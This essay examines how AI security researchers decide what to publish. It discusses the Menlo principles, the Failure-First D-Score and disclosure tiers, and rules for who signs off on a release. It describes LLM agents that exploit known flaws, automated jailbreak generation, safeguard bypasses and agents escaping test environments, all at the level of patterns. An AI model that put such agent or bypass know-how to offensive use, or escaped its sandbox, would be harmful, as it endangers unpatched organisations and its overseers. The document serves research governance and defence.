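# Ethics charters and stakeholder sign-off for releasing dual-use AI security research

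## The decision to release dangerous AI security findings

Researchers in AI security look for ways around the safeguards of language models, measure how much damage someone could do by misusing a model, and build AI agents that break into computer systems. Much of what they learn consists of *dual-use findings*, research results that help both those who defend systems and those who attack them. Because publishing such a finding can help attackers as well as warn people in time to repair a weakness, a group must first decide what to release, to whom and when. Some groups decide case by case, while others commit in advance to an *ethics charter*, a written set of principles for their research and publication decisions. A group may also require *sign-off*, the recorded agreement of named people or bodies, before a release can go ahead.

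Suppose a university team has built an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out with ordinary hacking tools and reads the result. In test networks set up by the team, the agent breaks in through known flaws, which public databases already list and vendors have usually fixed. The team could publish three things: how often the agent succeeds, a description of the method detailed enough for others to follow, and the code. Code, prompts, data and trained models are *artefacts*, things released with a finding that people can use directly.

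The team should decide separately whether to release the headline result, the description of the agent and the code, because each helps different people. A head of IT who reads the headline result learns that old, unpatched servers have become cheaper to attack, and needs little else to act on it. A rival research group or a competent criminal group can rebuild the agent from a good description. Someone with hardly any skill would need the code. All of them are *stakeholders*, meaning anyone whom a release can help or harm, whether or not they have a say in it. The term also includes a hospital that runs an old server and has never heard of the team.

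*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws, rebuilding the vulnerable software in a sandbox. Given the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 87% of them within five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7% of the flaws within five attempts. The researchers published these results and an outline of the method, including the agent's tools and the length of its code, which was 91 lines. They withheld the prompt, which was about a thousand tokens long, for ethical reasons, but offered it on request.

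It is hard to say whether withholding the prompt was the right choice. A competent programmer can write 91 lines without much help, so the missing prompt probably slowed down only people who could not write their own, though those may well be the people worth slowing down. Other teams have chosen differently. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audited 54 papers that introduce agents of this kind and found that 21 came with public code.

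### Flaws with an owner, and capabilities without one

The obvious starting point for releasing dangerous AI findings is *coordinated disclosure*, a routine already used in computer security. Whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public, with an agreed date for publication. Some AI findings fit this routine well. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports weaknesses in several frameworks that people use to build AI agents. Those frameworks have maintainers, so the researchers told them first. The public paper gives aggregate results and leaves out the product names, version numbers and attack scripts, which the researchers plan to release once fixes exist or an agreed date arrives.

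The same routine is hard to apply to the university team's work because the team has no obvious party to call. The flaws are old, and the vendors know about them. The new finding is a general ability to exploit such flaws cheaply and without a skilled operator, and nobody owns that ability or can ship a patch for it. The company whose model drives the agent could train the model to refuse, or watch its customers for this sort of use. Either measure would help somewhat, but anyone with the code can run it with another company's model. A safeguard bypass, a technique that makes a model do what its developer trained or set it to refuse, is a mixed case. The developer is an obvious party to call, but the same technique may work on several developers' models.

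The security field argued for years over how much detail about a flaw to withhold. Some people opposed coordination and favoured *full disclosure*, the practice of publishing a flaw's details openly so that defenders can act and vendors have to. The mailing list Bugtraq was a forum for this from 1993. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, argued that secrecy leaves defenders exposed and uninformed, because the honest finder is often not the first finder and exploits tend to surface between the private report and the patch anyway. Critics answered that overworked administrators could not keep up and that the lists were helping attackers. Rauch pointed to a then recent flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server, where millions of machines were vulnerable and the exploit was public, but relatively few attacks followed. Two years later the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in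 the same server, and some people blamed the security firm eEye for publishing too much detail in its advisory. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, still defended openness. Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy", and Schneier (2001) replied that Microsoft was trying to restrict the flow of information about vulnerabilities. The two camps were closer than these exchanges suggest, since Rauch himself noted that many people warned the vendor before publishing and that Bugtraq encouraged them to.

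Both sides also assumed that some vendor could write a patch, but they disagreed about how to get it written and installed. Neither position gives much guidance on findings that have no such vendor.

### The four Menlo principles

Academic security researchers usually take their ethics from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), which was written for computing research in general. Dittrich and Kenneally led the working group behind it, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The report adapts medical research ethics to information technology and sets out four principles. One of its criticisms is that university review boards ask whether a project involves human subjects. The university team's project appears not to, since the agent attacks machines in a laboratory. *The Menlo Report* would have reviewers ask whether the work could harm humans, research subjects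 or not, and by that test the project clearly needs review.

*Respect for persons* is mostly about consent, and it also covers people who are not targets of the research but are affected by it. During the experiments, the team can meet it fairly easily by attacking only its own machines and keeping real users' data off them. Publication is harder because nobody can ask the owner of every unpatched server to consent to the release of a tool that could be used against it. Where researchers cannot reach everyone affected, Dittrich and Kenneally suggest going to a service provider or another body with the authority and means to reduce the harm.

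*Beneficence* calls for a systematic assessment of likely harms and benefits across all stakeholders. These include malicious actors, because the team has to think through what such people would do with the paper. The team has to identify the risks itself rather than leave them for a review board to spot. Only benefits to society count, not citations or a student's dissertation.

Under *justice*, the team has to ask who bears the burden of publication. Dittrich and Kenneally discuss vulnerability disclosure under this principle. Publication can help attackers more than developers or users in the short term, because attackers may exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it, so they call the calculation "a function of time". In the worked case, the burden falls on organisations that patch slowly, many of which are small or short of staff. Well-staffed security departments benefit most from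 the paper, and the team gets credit for it.

*Respect for law and public interest* covers legal due diligence, openness about methods and results, and accountability for the researchers' actions. The team should check computer crime law and its contract with the model provider. Publishing the method and the code would serve openness, but beneficence is a reason to withhold them. Dittrich and Kenneally let researchers vary the form and scope of what they make available according to the balance of risks and benefits. A team that withholds its code can still put on record what it withheld and why.

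The four principles come with no formula for weighing one against another and no recommended means of enforcement. A team could apply all four in good faith and decide either to release the code or to withhold it.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

To weigh a publication's benefits and harms, as beneficence requires, researchers need some account of who gains from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offered one after a public argument about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI initially declined to release in full. Advocates of openness borrowed arguments from software security, saying that malicious actors would build the system regardless, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy was no protection. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that these claims are often true of software flaws, but nobody had shown that they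 hold for AI research. They broke the question of who gains into factors that researchers can check case by case.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term *counterfactual possession* for what attackers would have learned without the publication. The more likely attackers are to discover a finding independently or get it from other attackers, the less publishing it adds. Shevlane and Dafoe want the whole population of would-be attackers counted, because most are less capable than a state intelligence service, which can build the university team's agent without help.

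Shevlane and Dafoe would have the university team disregard two common arguments for publishing: that another group will soon publish the same thing, and that earlier papers already contain most of it. They would have the team ask instead what decision it would want "rolled out across the whole field". This rule guards against a series of papers that each add a little, so that no single one ever counts as dangerous. It seems too strict when applied to earlier papers, though. Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 that an agent can exploit known flaws, and attackers have that knowledge whatever the team does now, so the team's headline result reveals very little. The method would reveal more if it included a technique that makes the agent much better than the published ones, because attackers don't already have that technique.

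The effect of a release also depends on how well attackers and defenders can use it. Some attackers never read research, and others lack the skill or money to apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on the kind of output. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable people who fell just short of it, while code helps less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. This is the best argument for making three separate decisions in the worked case, because the team's code and its method description help different attackers.

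The same reasoning applies to defenders. A small company that cannot afford a penetration test, an authorised break-in that looks for weaknesses, might learn a good deal by running the team's agent on its own network, provided it knows the agent exists and has someone who can act on the findings. Withholding the code keeps the agent from both the small company and the unskilled attacker, but perhaps only for a while, since a published paper often prompts other people to build the missing tool.

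Fields differ most in whether defenders can fix the weakness at all. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master-keyed locks and replacing them building by building. They thought much AI misuse was more like the locks. When criminals fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploit the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

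The worked case does not fit that conclusion neatly. The agent attacks software flaws, most of which already have a patch, and the difficulty is getting the patch installed. Fang and colleagues chose "one-day" vulnerabilities because these flaws are public but many systems have yet to receive the fix. A paper about an agent can't create patches, but it can persuade people to install them sooner. Nearly all of that effect comes from the headline result, and the code adds little. On these factors, the team has good reason to publish the headline result but a weak case for putting the code on the open internet, and it must decide whether to publish any new trick in the method. It could also give the code only to vetted people.

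Shevlane and Dafoe limited their analysis to deliberate misuse and left out the ordinary benefits of open science. Those benefits matter here because people outside the team can't check the main result if they can't run the agent, which gives a head of IT less reason to believe it.

### Why agents are harder to judge

The team can apply these factors only if it knows roughly what it is releasing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that a team releasing an autonomous agent does not know this, because the agent's actions, impact and users are all "indeterminate".

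Older hacking tools follow fixed rules and do much the same thing on every run. An agent's actions come from a language model, which may act differently each time and may invent its reasons afterwards. Users can also replace the model. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds in good safeguards, and a user who then swaps in a stronger model that gets past them, without changing the tool's code. That scenario is hypothetical, but a similar jump in capability has already happened. Reported success rates for Cochise, a testing agent that Happe and Cito built, were 16 to 25 times higher once a newer generation of models arrived around the end of 2025. A team that publishes its code because the agent is too weak to do harm is assuming that later models won't make it dangerous.

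Impact is hard to predict because an agent has no particular target. An ordinary exploit works against one flaw in one product, so its author can warn the vendor and wait for a fix. An agent gets a goal and a set of tools, and Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching students how to break into systems. They call responsible (or coordinated) disclosure "practically infeasible" for agents. However, any new flaw an agent finds should still go to the vendor in the usual way. Agents can also escape their test environments, as some at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, compromising other organisations' systems. The university team knows how its agent behaved on its own test networks, but that is weaker evidence than it seems of how the agent would behave elsewhere.

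Offensive tools used to require long training, during which people learned the profession's ethics along with its skills. Now someone with no training can rent a model by the token and ask it to do the work. Recent experiments suggest that small models can get competitive results on a user's own hardware, where no model company can act as a gatekeeper. In July 2026, an attacker used an openly available agent framework to break into Thailand's finance ministry, which is the incident most directly relevant to the team's code.

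Happe and colleagues concede that none of these properties is new individually. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, opened hacking to many more people, but it contained a fixed set of attacks and a human chose the target. They argue that the combination is new, and that it matters because limits in one respect used to make up for looseness in another. This argument is conceptual and they offer no measurements to support it, but it seems right. It also matters in practice, because a university team cannot determine what a future model will do inside its agent but has some control over who receives the code, at least at first.

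They also judge that the short-term advantage goes to attackers, but their own evidence is mixed. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool found on billions of devices, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 after a flood of worthless machine-written ones. Yet Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, against an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and it credits many of them to an AI model. That is a large gain for defence, but only for software that updates itself, and the university team's agent threatens machines that nobody updates.

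With this much uncertainty, a team can usually justify the answer it wanted. The people deciding get the credit for publishing, while any harm falls on strangers. A charter backed by sign-off is an attempt to settle part of the decision before the team has a result it is excited about. People have doubted whether such documents have any effect for nearly as long as the idea has existed. In 2018, people studying the malicious use of AI were already asking what institutions it would take to make ethics statements more than technological "greenwash", and whether community standards should include duties of reporting and accountability.

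## Writing a charter and scoring a finding against it

A charter can settle the university team's question only if it forbids some release the team might want to make. "We do not post runnable attack code on the open internet" is such a rule. The team could follow "We weigh benefits against risks" and still release whatever it likes. The charter should also name the person or body that applies the rule, because someone will at least have to decide whether code with its prompts removed still counts as runnable. It should also state what follows a breach. Even a mild consequence, such as a published correction, gives people a reason to look up the rule when a deadline is close. The Menlo principles leave all of this to the researchers who adopt them.

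### The CREST and BigScience charters

In June 2026, CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity companies, launched a charter on the use of AI in security services. Simpson (2026), in *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter*, counted about 60 founding signatories in 15 countries, more than a tenth of CREST's members. More had joined by the time Infosecurity Magazine published *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*. To sign, an organisation must name an authorised representative, agree to a public listing and show what CREST calls a legitimate interest in the field.

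Signatories support CREST's nine principles, nearly all of which concern a security company's dealings with its clients. The company tells clients about AI use that may affect them, keeps reviewable records, and keeps the AI within the scope the client agreed. The principle on data handling sets the clearest limit, since the company may use and store client data only for agreed purposes. Several others are qualified, so that controls should be "proportionate" and fallback arrangements should exist "where practical". Each company chooses who applies the principles, though they must be competent staff who oversee the AI and step in when needed.

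CREST describes the charter as a "voluntary commitment" and names no penalty for breaking it. Signatories agree to support the principles publicly, to recognise them as a practical foundation, and to help shape trustworthy services. This commits them to endorsing the principles, which is weaker than committing to follow them. CovertSwarm, a security firm and founding signatory, treats the principles as questions a customer should ask before buying AI-assisted attack testing. This is probably their best use, because a customer can turn a principle into a contract term, and breaking a contract has consequences. The university team has no customer, however, and none of the nine principles covers the publication of research, so the team could sign the charter and still post its code the same day.

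BigScience, an open research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, released the multilingual language model BLOOM in 2022. The collaboration's ethical charter gives the reasons for restricting the model's use, but its values, such as openness, inclusivity and responsibility, are too general to decide a release. BigScience put its prohibitions in the model's licence instead, where they are legally enforceable. The licence forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the same restrictions. Documentation published with the model describes its intended uses and limits.

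A licence binds the people who receive a release, though, and the university team has not yet decided whether to release anything. A clause against attacking other people's networks would have some influence on a security company that wanted to run the agent. It would be unlikely to deter criminals who break into hospitals, because they are already committing a worse offence than breach of licence.

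### Failure-First's charter

Failure-First is a small project that studies how AI systems fail, especially models that control robots. In March 2026 it adopted a Research Ethics Charter with seven principles, three of which directly concern publication.

The first of these is to publish patterns rather than working attacks. Failure-First will say publicly that demanding a rigid output format can weaken a model's safeguards, but it keeps the prompts that exploit this, tuned settings and any code that automates attacks in a private repository. The rule applies to blog posts, papers and briefings for regulators. The university team's code would clearly break it, while the headline result would pass. The method description is harder to judge. Failure-First concedes that the line is not always clear, because a general pattern can also show an attacker where to concentrate.

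The next step is to screen for harm caused by the research itself. Failure-First calls this "iatrogenic" screening, after the medical term for harm caused by treatment. Before publication, the lead researcher asks whether the finding would create a capability for harm that the public does not already have. If so, they ask whether the value to defenders exceeds the value to attackers, and how little they can disclose while still serving the defensive purpose.

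The question about the least disclosure is the most useful of these for the university team. If the purpose is to get people to patch faster, the headline result is enough. If the purpose includes letting small companies test their own networks, those companies also need the code. The answer depends on how the lead researcher, who wants to publish, describes the purpose.

Failure-First then scores every finding for risk, and the score determines how much of the finding it may disclose. The charter prohibits some things and names at least one person who applies it. The consequences of a breach are less clear. Failure-First has described no penalty, and in practice it records its lapses in later reports.

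### Scoring a finding

The D-Score (Disclosure Risk Score) is the sum of a finding's ratings on four dimensions, each rated from 0 to 3. Failure-First defines the levels roughly as follows.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Pattern only | General mechanism | Enough for an expert to reproduce | Complete detail, ready to copy and paste |
| Reproducibility | Impossible from the disclosure alone | An expert could do it with moderate effort | A competent software engineer could do it with public tools | Anyone with online access to a model could do it |
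| Target scope | No deployed systems | One version or configuration | A model family, a type of deployment or an industry | Most or all systems in a category |
| Lack of defences | A tested defence is ready to deploy | Partial defences exist | No tested defence, but a clear direction for research | No known defence, and the weakness is structural |

A total of 0 to 3 allows full disclosure. At 4 to 6, disclosure is restricted, so the researchers publish the method but share prompts and tuned settings only with other evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. At 7 to 9, disclosure is coordinated, so they must tell affected vendors, standards bodies and regulators before publishing anything, and then publish only the general pattern. At 10 to 12, they publish nothing.

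Failure-First counts the four dimensions equally for the decent reason that weights can hide their author's preferences inside a formula. It recommends that a researcher who thinks one dimension matters more write down why and adjust the threshold openly instead. It also calls for a dated record with the scorers' names, a one-line reason for each rating, the resulting action and a review date. Researchers should complete this record before they submit a paper, post anything online, share the finding outside the project or describe the capability in a grant application.

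In the worked case, the scores come out like this.

| Output | Specificity | Reproducibility | Target scope | Lack of defences | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Full disclosure |
| Method description | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Restricted |
| Code | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Coordinated |

Nobody can carry out an attack with a success rate alone, so the headline result gets 0 for specificity and reproducibility. An expert could rebuild the agent from the method description with some effort, and almost anyone could run the code. Target scope is 2 for all three outputs because the agent threatens a broad class of systems, those running unpatched software. For defences, the team settles on 1. Patches exist for most of the flaws, which might justify a 0, but many owners have not installed them.

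Each of the three totals is at the top of its tier, so one more point would move it into the next tier. A colleague could easily argue that target scope deserves a 3, since the agent attacks known flaws in general and not one product or industry. All three outputs share that rating, so the totals would become 4, 7 and 10.

The change would hardly affect the headline result, because a success rate contains no prompts or settings to withhold. The paper would lose its method description, since the coordinated tier permits only the general pattern. The team, which can now discuss the code with vendors, would have to keep it entirely to itself. Lowering the defence rating to 0, by contrast, would leave every output in its present tier.

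Failure-First tries to control this sort of disagreement by having both the researcher who produced a finding and an independent ethics reviewer score it. If their scores differ by more than two points on any dimension, they discuss and record the difference and use the higher score. But on a scale from 0 to 3, only scores of 0 and 3 are more than two points apart, so the scorers could differ by two points on all four dimensions, eight points in total, without having to discuss it. It would be better to discuss any difference that changes the tier.

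### What the total hides

Of the 256 possible combinations of ratings, 44 add up to 6, but they do not all describe similar risks. Failure-First's own example is a claim that no robot controlled by AI can be fully capable, certifiably safe and transparent at once. It scored 0 each for specificity and reproducibility, and 3 each for target scope and lack of defences. An attack that scores 2, 2, 1 and 1 has the same total, but an attacker can do quite a lot with it and nothing with the claim about robots. Failure-First published the claim in full, despite the result of its own score, because the two zeros made the risk negligible.

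The total can also understate a danger. The university team's method description gets only 1 for reproducibility because rebuilding the agent takes an expert, and this keeps it in the restricted tier. But one expert who rebuilds the agent can sell it to any number of people who couldn't rebuild it themselves. Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them would work better for the robot example, where a zero means there is nothing to use. But it would work badly for the code if somebody rated the defences at 0, because the code's score would then fall to zero, as if every owner had installed the patch.

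Other results of the arithmetic look more like accidental rules. A copy-and-paste attack that anyone can run scores at least 6, so it can never qualify for full disclosure, even if it works only on software that nobody uses any more. Partial withholding may also change the outcome very little. If the university team released its code without the prompts, specificity and reproducibility might each drop to 2, but the total would be 7, which is still in the coordinated tier.

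Nobody has shown that a higher score means more harm. Failure-First set the thresholds by judgement and tried them on five of its own findings. It admits that it designed the score to match its existing practice, has not measured how closely different scorers agree, and has no data on what happened after disclosures at different scores. It also overrode the score for a finding that harmless-sounding instructions can add up to dangerous actions by a robot. The general description of that finding scored 10, at which nothing should be published in any form, but Failure-First had already published it and judged that correct, withholding only the detailed scenarios. This exception seems sensible, as does the one for the claim about robots. But two of the five examples needed exceptions, and both exceptions favoured what the project had already done, so the score looks more like a way of organising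 a discussion than a limit on publication.

Researchers are supposed to rescore a finding when circumstances change, for instance when a new defence appears, another group publishes the same finding, more vulnerable systems come into use, or twelve months have passed. The list does not include a more capable model, which may be the most important change for an agent such as Happe and Cito's Cochise. The university team would have to add that trigger.

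It should probably also amend the rule for incidents. Failure-First would treat a finding as one tier less restricted after a real attack of the same kind, because an incident creates a duty to inform people. That makes sense for the headline result but seems backwards for the code, since the incident is also evidence that criminals want such a tool.

### The five-tier disclosure framework

Some research programs generate attacks automatically, test them against models and keep the ones that work. Failure-First ran one for the first time on 23 March 2026, and in 40 rounds its collection grew from 10 attack prompts to 49. The next day it published Report 186, which proposes a disclosure framework for this kind of work. The framework has six tiers, numbered 0 to 5, although Failure-First calls it a five-tier framework.

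| Tier | What it covers | What happens | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The plan for an experiment | Researchers register targets, methods and disclosure plans before starting | Any |
| 1 | General patterns | Publication straight after internal review | 0–6 |
| 2 | Methods an expert could reproduce, without runnable code | Peer-reviewed publication, with at least 30 days' notice to model providers | 4–7 |
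| 3 | Weaknesses of particular models | 90 days' notice to the provider before any public disclosure | 7–9 |
| 4 | Working prompts and runnable code | Held privately, with a review every six months | 10–12 |
| 5 | Material that breaks the experiment's own safety limits | No publication, and removal from the working collection | None |

Tier 0 improves on the score alone. By the time a team has a working agent, it has months of effort to justify, and a plan written beforehand at least shows what the team intended to do with the result. Tier 5 covers cases where the program changes the harmful request itself instead of only rewording the persuasion around it. Failure-First calls for researchers to check at least a tenth of the retained prompts for this change after every run.

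The score ranges overlap, and a finding that fits two tiers goes in the stricter one. The university team's headline result, with a score of 3, fits only Tier 1. The method description, with a score of 6, fits Tiers 1 and 2, so it goes in Tier 2. The code's score of 9 points to Tier 3, but Tier 4's description covers runnable code. Failure-First's rule covers overlapping scores but gives no clear way to resolve a conflict between the score and the type of material. A cautious team would choose Tier 4 and keep the code private, which makes the code's score irrelevant.

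Report 186 makes a good argument against withholding everything. Competent attackers need only a hint of where to look to find many of these techniques themselves, while defenders need to know which attacks work on which models and how often, so secrecy hurts defenders more. But the report justifies Tier 4 by saying that defenders do not need the exact prompts, because patterns, methods and a list of weak models are enough. These claims are hard to reconcile. Failure-First partly does so by letting a model provider request the prompts under a confidentiality agreement, but the provider would first have to know that the prompts exist.

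The same argument is weaker in the worked case, because a hospital with an old server can learn that it should install a patch without the agent's code, though it might need the code to find out which of its servers to patch first.

### Whether Failure-First followed its own rules

In Report 176, an early use of the charter, Failure-First scored the attack-generating program's code at 8, the collection of prompts it had produced at 10 and the general knowledge of how it works at 7. The code and the prompts stayed private, as their scores required. A score of 7 is in the coordinated tier, so the general knowledge should have gone to affected parties before publication. But Failure-First had already described it in a blog post on 23 March 2026, the date of both the program's first run and Report 176.

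No record shows that coordination preceded the post, and the dates leave no time for companies to respond to the results. Report 176 lists the lack of notice to model providers as a gap in the program's safeguards. It also says that the post appeared before the ethics report was complete, and that the analysis should have come first. One passage requires notice only for scores above 7, which would exempt a finding scored at exactly 7. But the report assigns the finding to coordinated disclosure, and then calls the post appropriate.

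The post probably did little harm. It left out the prompts and the results for particular models, and other researchers had been publishing automated attack methods since 2023, some of them more capable. The problem is that a day later, Report 186 cited the post as a proper example of Tier 1 disclosure, even though its score was above the Tier 1 limit of 6. The report also recommended publishing such knowledge immediately. Failure-First may well be right about that, but if so, it should have changed the score or the threshold and explained why.

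Within days, Failure-First again did things in the wrong order. For Report 322, dated 27 March, it tested a public collection of safeguard bypasses on several models and did the ethics analysis afterwards. The report says the analysis should have come first. It also recommends giving two model developers 90 days' notice of the test results, and says that nobody had started that process. The report, which names both developers and the models concerned, is now on the project's website. Failure-First's *Our Commitment* promises to notify vendors before public disclosure when the project finds a weakness in a particular model.

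In an older review, Failure-First reasoned differently about notifying vendors. The review covered a planned experiment on whether long stretches of harmless text weaken a model's safeguards. Failure-First used a different scale, decided to keep the tool private, and concluded that it didn't need to notify any vendor because the weakness probably affected every model of the same general design. Under the D-Score, a weakness that widespread would get the highest rating for target scope, which would move it closer to the coordinated tier. Both positions are defensible, since no single company can fix a weakness that everyone has, but more people also need to know about it. A charter has to choose between them in advance so that researchers can't pick whichever reason suits the case.

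Even the scoring criteria vary. Failure-First's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* lists five: novelty, specificity, scalability, asymmetry between defensive value and offensive risk, and the availability of mitigations. Only specificity and mitigation are also among the four dimensions above, and the post gives no scale or thresholds. Report 322 instead considers usefulness to attackers, usefulness to defenders and whether the information is already public, and it assigns tiers without adding up numbers.

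The choice of list would matter for the university team. Novelty counts in favour of releasing the headline result, which is no longer new. Scalability counts heavily against releasing the code, because one person can use it against thousands of machines. Asymmetry directly covers the benefit of publication, which the four-dimension version covers only through the state of the defences. The five criteria are arguably better, but a team can't use them to check a decision until somebody defines what a high or low rating means.

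### Reviewers who are AI agents

Report 186 is signed by Nyssa of Traken, a character from the television series *Doctor Who*, and other reports credit Rose Tyler and Clara Oswald. Failure-First states on its team page that every member except its founder, Adrian Wedd, is a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a standing brief and a set of responsibilities. Wedd sets the direction, reviews the findings, decides what to publish and takes responsibility for it.

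Report 186 identifies Nyssa as the author of the D-Score, and the same agent role wrote the ethics analysis of the attack-generating program. If another agent role supplies the researcher's score, both scores come from one company's models, working to briefs within one project. The models may well make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a rating is right. Report 322 says it reflects the judgement of "a single ethics reviewer" and names the Nyssa role, but a reader who had not seen the team page could easily assume the reviewer was a person.

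A researcher can reasonably use an agent to look for risks they have missed, and it can do so at any hour without holding back to spare a colleague's feelings. But the agent's independence is questionable. Report 176 names Anthropic among the developers with an interest in this work, so an Anthropic product is helping to decide what Anthropic and its competitors should be told.

This leaves Wedd as the only human check. Failure-First's *The March Sprint* lists more than 20 research reports, 58 legal memos and 99 blog posts in its figures for March 2026. If those all date from that month, they come to nearly six documents a day. He may read every one closely, but at that rate a blog post could go out before its ethics review.

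Failure-First has also scored its own independence on seven criteria, which include diverse funding, a body that makes safety decisions separately from commercial ones, outside audit and incident reporting. It gives itself about 9 points out of 21, the highest score in its own comparison, and says that no AI safety organisation scores above 6. It funds itself and chooses its own research, but it has no independent audit, formal body for safety decisions or system for reporting incidents. These missing items would also have helped in March, since an outside auditor could have asked for the notification records.

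Failure-First deserves credit for reporting several of these faults itself and publishing enough for outsiders to find the others. Most groups that make such decisions informally leave nothing to check. The university team could ask a security researcher in another department to fill in the D-Score form without seeing the team's own ratings. If that researcher gives target scope a 3, the code moves into the tier where nobody outside may have it, and the charter needs to state whether the team can overrule the researcher.

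## Choosing who must agree and what a refusal does

If the colleague who scored the code thinks it is too dangerous to release, the university team can ignore that opinion unless the charter gives it some force. The charter has to specify who gets a say, how much power each of them has, how their votes combine, and what happens when someone refuses or never replies.

### Seven candidates for sign-off

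At least seven people or bodies could plausibly have a say over the team's headline result, method description and code.

| Candidate | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher | How the agent works and where it fails | Credit for the paper, and more of it if others use the code |
| Uninvolved colleague | Security research in general | Little directly |
| University | The law, its contracts and its own liability | Prestige from a good paper, blame after an incident |
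| Model developer | How customers misuse the model and what its safeguards catch | A better-protected product, or bad publicity |
| Vendors of the affected software | How many customers have yet to install a patch | Fewer attacks on customers, fewer awkward questions |
| Government body | What criminals and foreign states are doing, some of it secret | Better national defence, or a tool for its own intelligence services |
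| Someone speaking for the public | What a break-in does to a hospital or a small company | Fewer attacks on people who get no credit for the paper |

An uninvolved colleague probably comes closest to being both well informed and impartial. They can read the code and will get no credit for the research, although they may hope for a lenient review when their own paper needs a signature.

A national cybersecurity agency could tell the team whether criminals already have tools like the agent, and much of the case for publishing depends on that. But the agency might be unable to give its reasons, and the team would then have to take its word.

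The public's representative is the easiest to leave out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine three agents who could each take some step. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A vote among only the three would approve it. Such a vote can also lean towards action because anyone who thought the step a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. In security research, people who think nobody should build hacking agents don't build them, so a panel of agent researchers leaves out their view.

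Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. The university team could reasonably choose someone who runs the computers at a small hospital, since that person would know better than anyone in the department how long it takes to install a patch.

### Consultation, delay and veto

A stakeholder can have a say in a release in three different ways. If the team must *consult* them, it shows them the proposal and answers any objection, but may then go ahead. Someone with a power of *delay* can hold up the release for a fixed period. Someone with a *veto* can stop the release until they withdraw the veto or somebody with the authority overrules it.

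If the agent found a new flaw, the vendor of the affected software should be able to delay release of the details while it writes a patch, but it could use a veto to avoid writing one at all. For the old flaws in the worked case, most patches already exist, so consulting the vendors is enough. The model developer could use a delay to improve its monitoring of customers, but it should not have a veto, because a company that can stop research on its own product can also suppress criticism of it.

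The uninvolved colleague is a better person to hold a veto, at least over the code. The university may have one whatever the charter says, since it employs the researchers and signs their contracts. The hospital's representative should at least be consulted, and there is a fair argument for letting them delay the code's release so the hospital has time to patch its servers.

Each power should apply to a particular output. Otherwise, a colleague who objects only to the code must either block the headline result too or let everything through. Agreement should also apply to a particular version. If the team later connects the agent to a much stronger model, the signatories have not agreed to release the new version.

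The charter also needs a rule for when someone doesn't reply. Treating silence as refusal lets a university lawyer block a paper by not answering an email, while treating it as consent lets the team get its code approved by asking for signatures when people are on holiday. If someone only has a right to be consulted, their silence does little harm, and the team can go ahead after the deadline. A power to delay the release can lapse. But if someone with a veto doesn't reply, the request should go to a named deputy, because they were given the veto on the view that releasing without their judgement was too risky.

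A refusal should come with a reason, a review date and, where possible, a change that would remove the objection. Without a reason, the team cannot tell whether the signatory is worried about criminals or about the university's reputation. If the reason is itself sensitive, the signatory could give it privately to one other person. Status also affects how easily someone can refuse. A doctoral student with a formal veto would need some courage to use it on a project led by their supervisor.

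### How voting rules change the mistakes

Suppose the charter names five signatories who judge each release independently. Each objects to 10% of safe releases and fails to object to 30% of dangerous ones. We can use these invented rates to compare approval rules.

Suppose each of five panel members independently approves a safe release 90% of the time and misses the danger in a dangerous one 30% of the time. If all five must agree, the panel approves 59% of safe releases (0.9⁵) and blocks the other 41%. It approves about 0.2% of dangerous releases (0.3⁵), because all five members would have to miss the danger.

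Under a majority rule, a five-person panel decides wrongly only if at least three members err. If each errs independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five members err, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing those members. If each member has a 0.1 chance of rejecting a safe release, the panel blocks under 1% of safe releases. If each has a 0.3 chance of approving a dangerous one, the panel lets 16% of dangerous releases through.

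| Rule | Safe releases blocked | Dangerous releases let through |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 30% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 16% |
| Four of five must agree | 8% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 41% | 0.2% |

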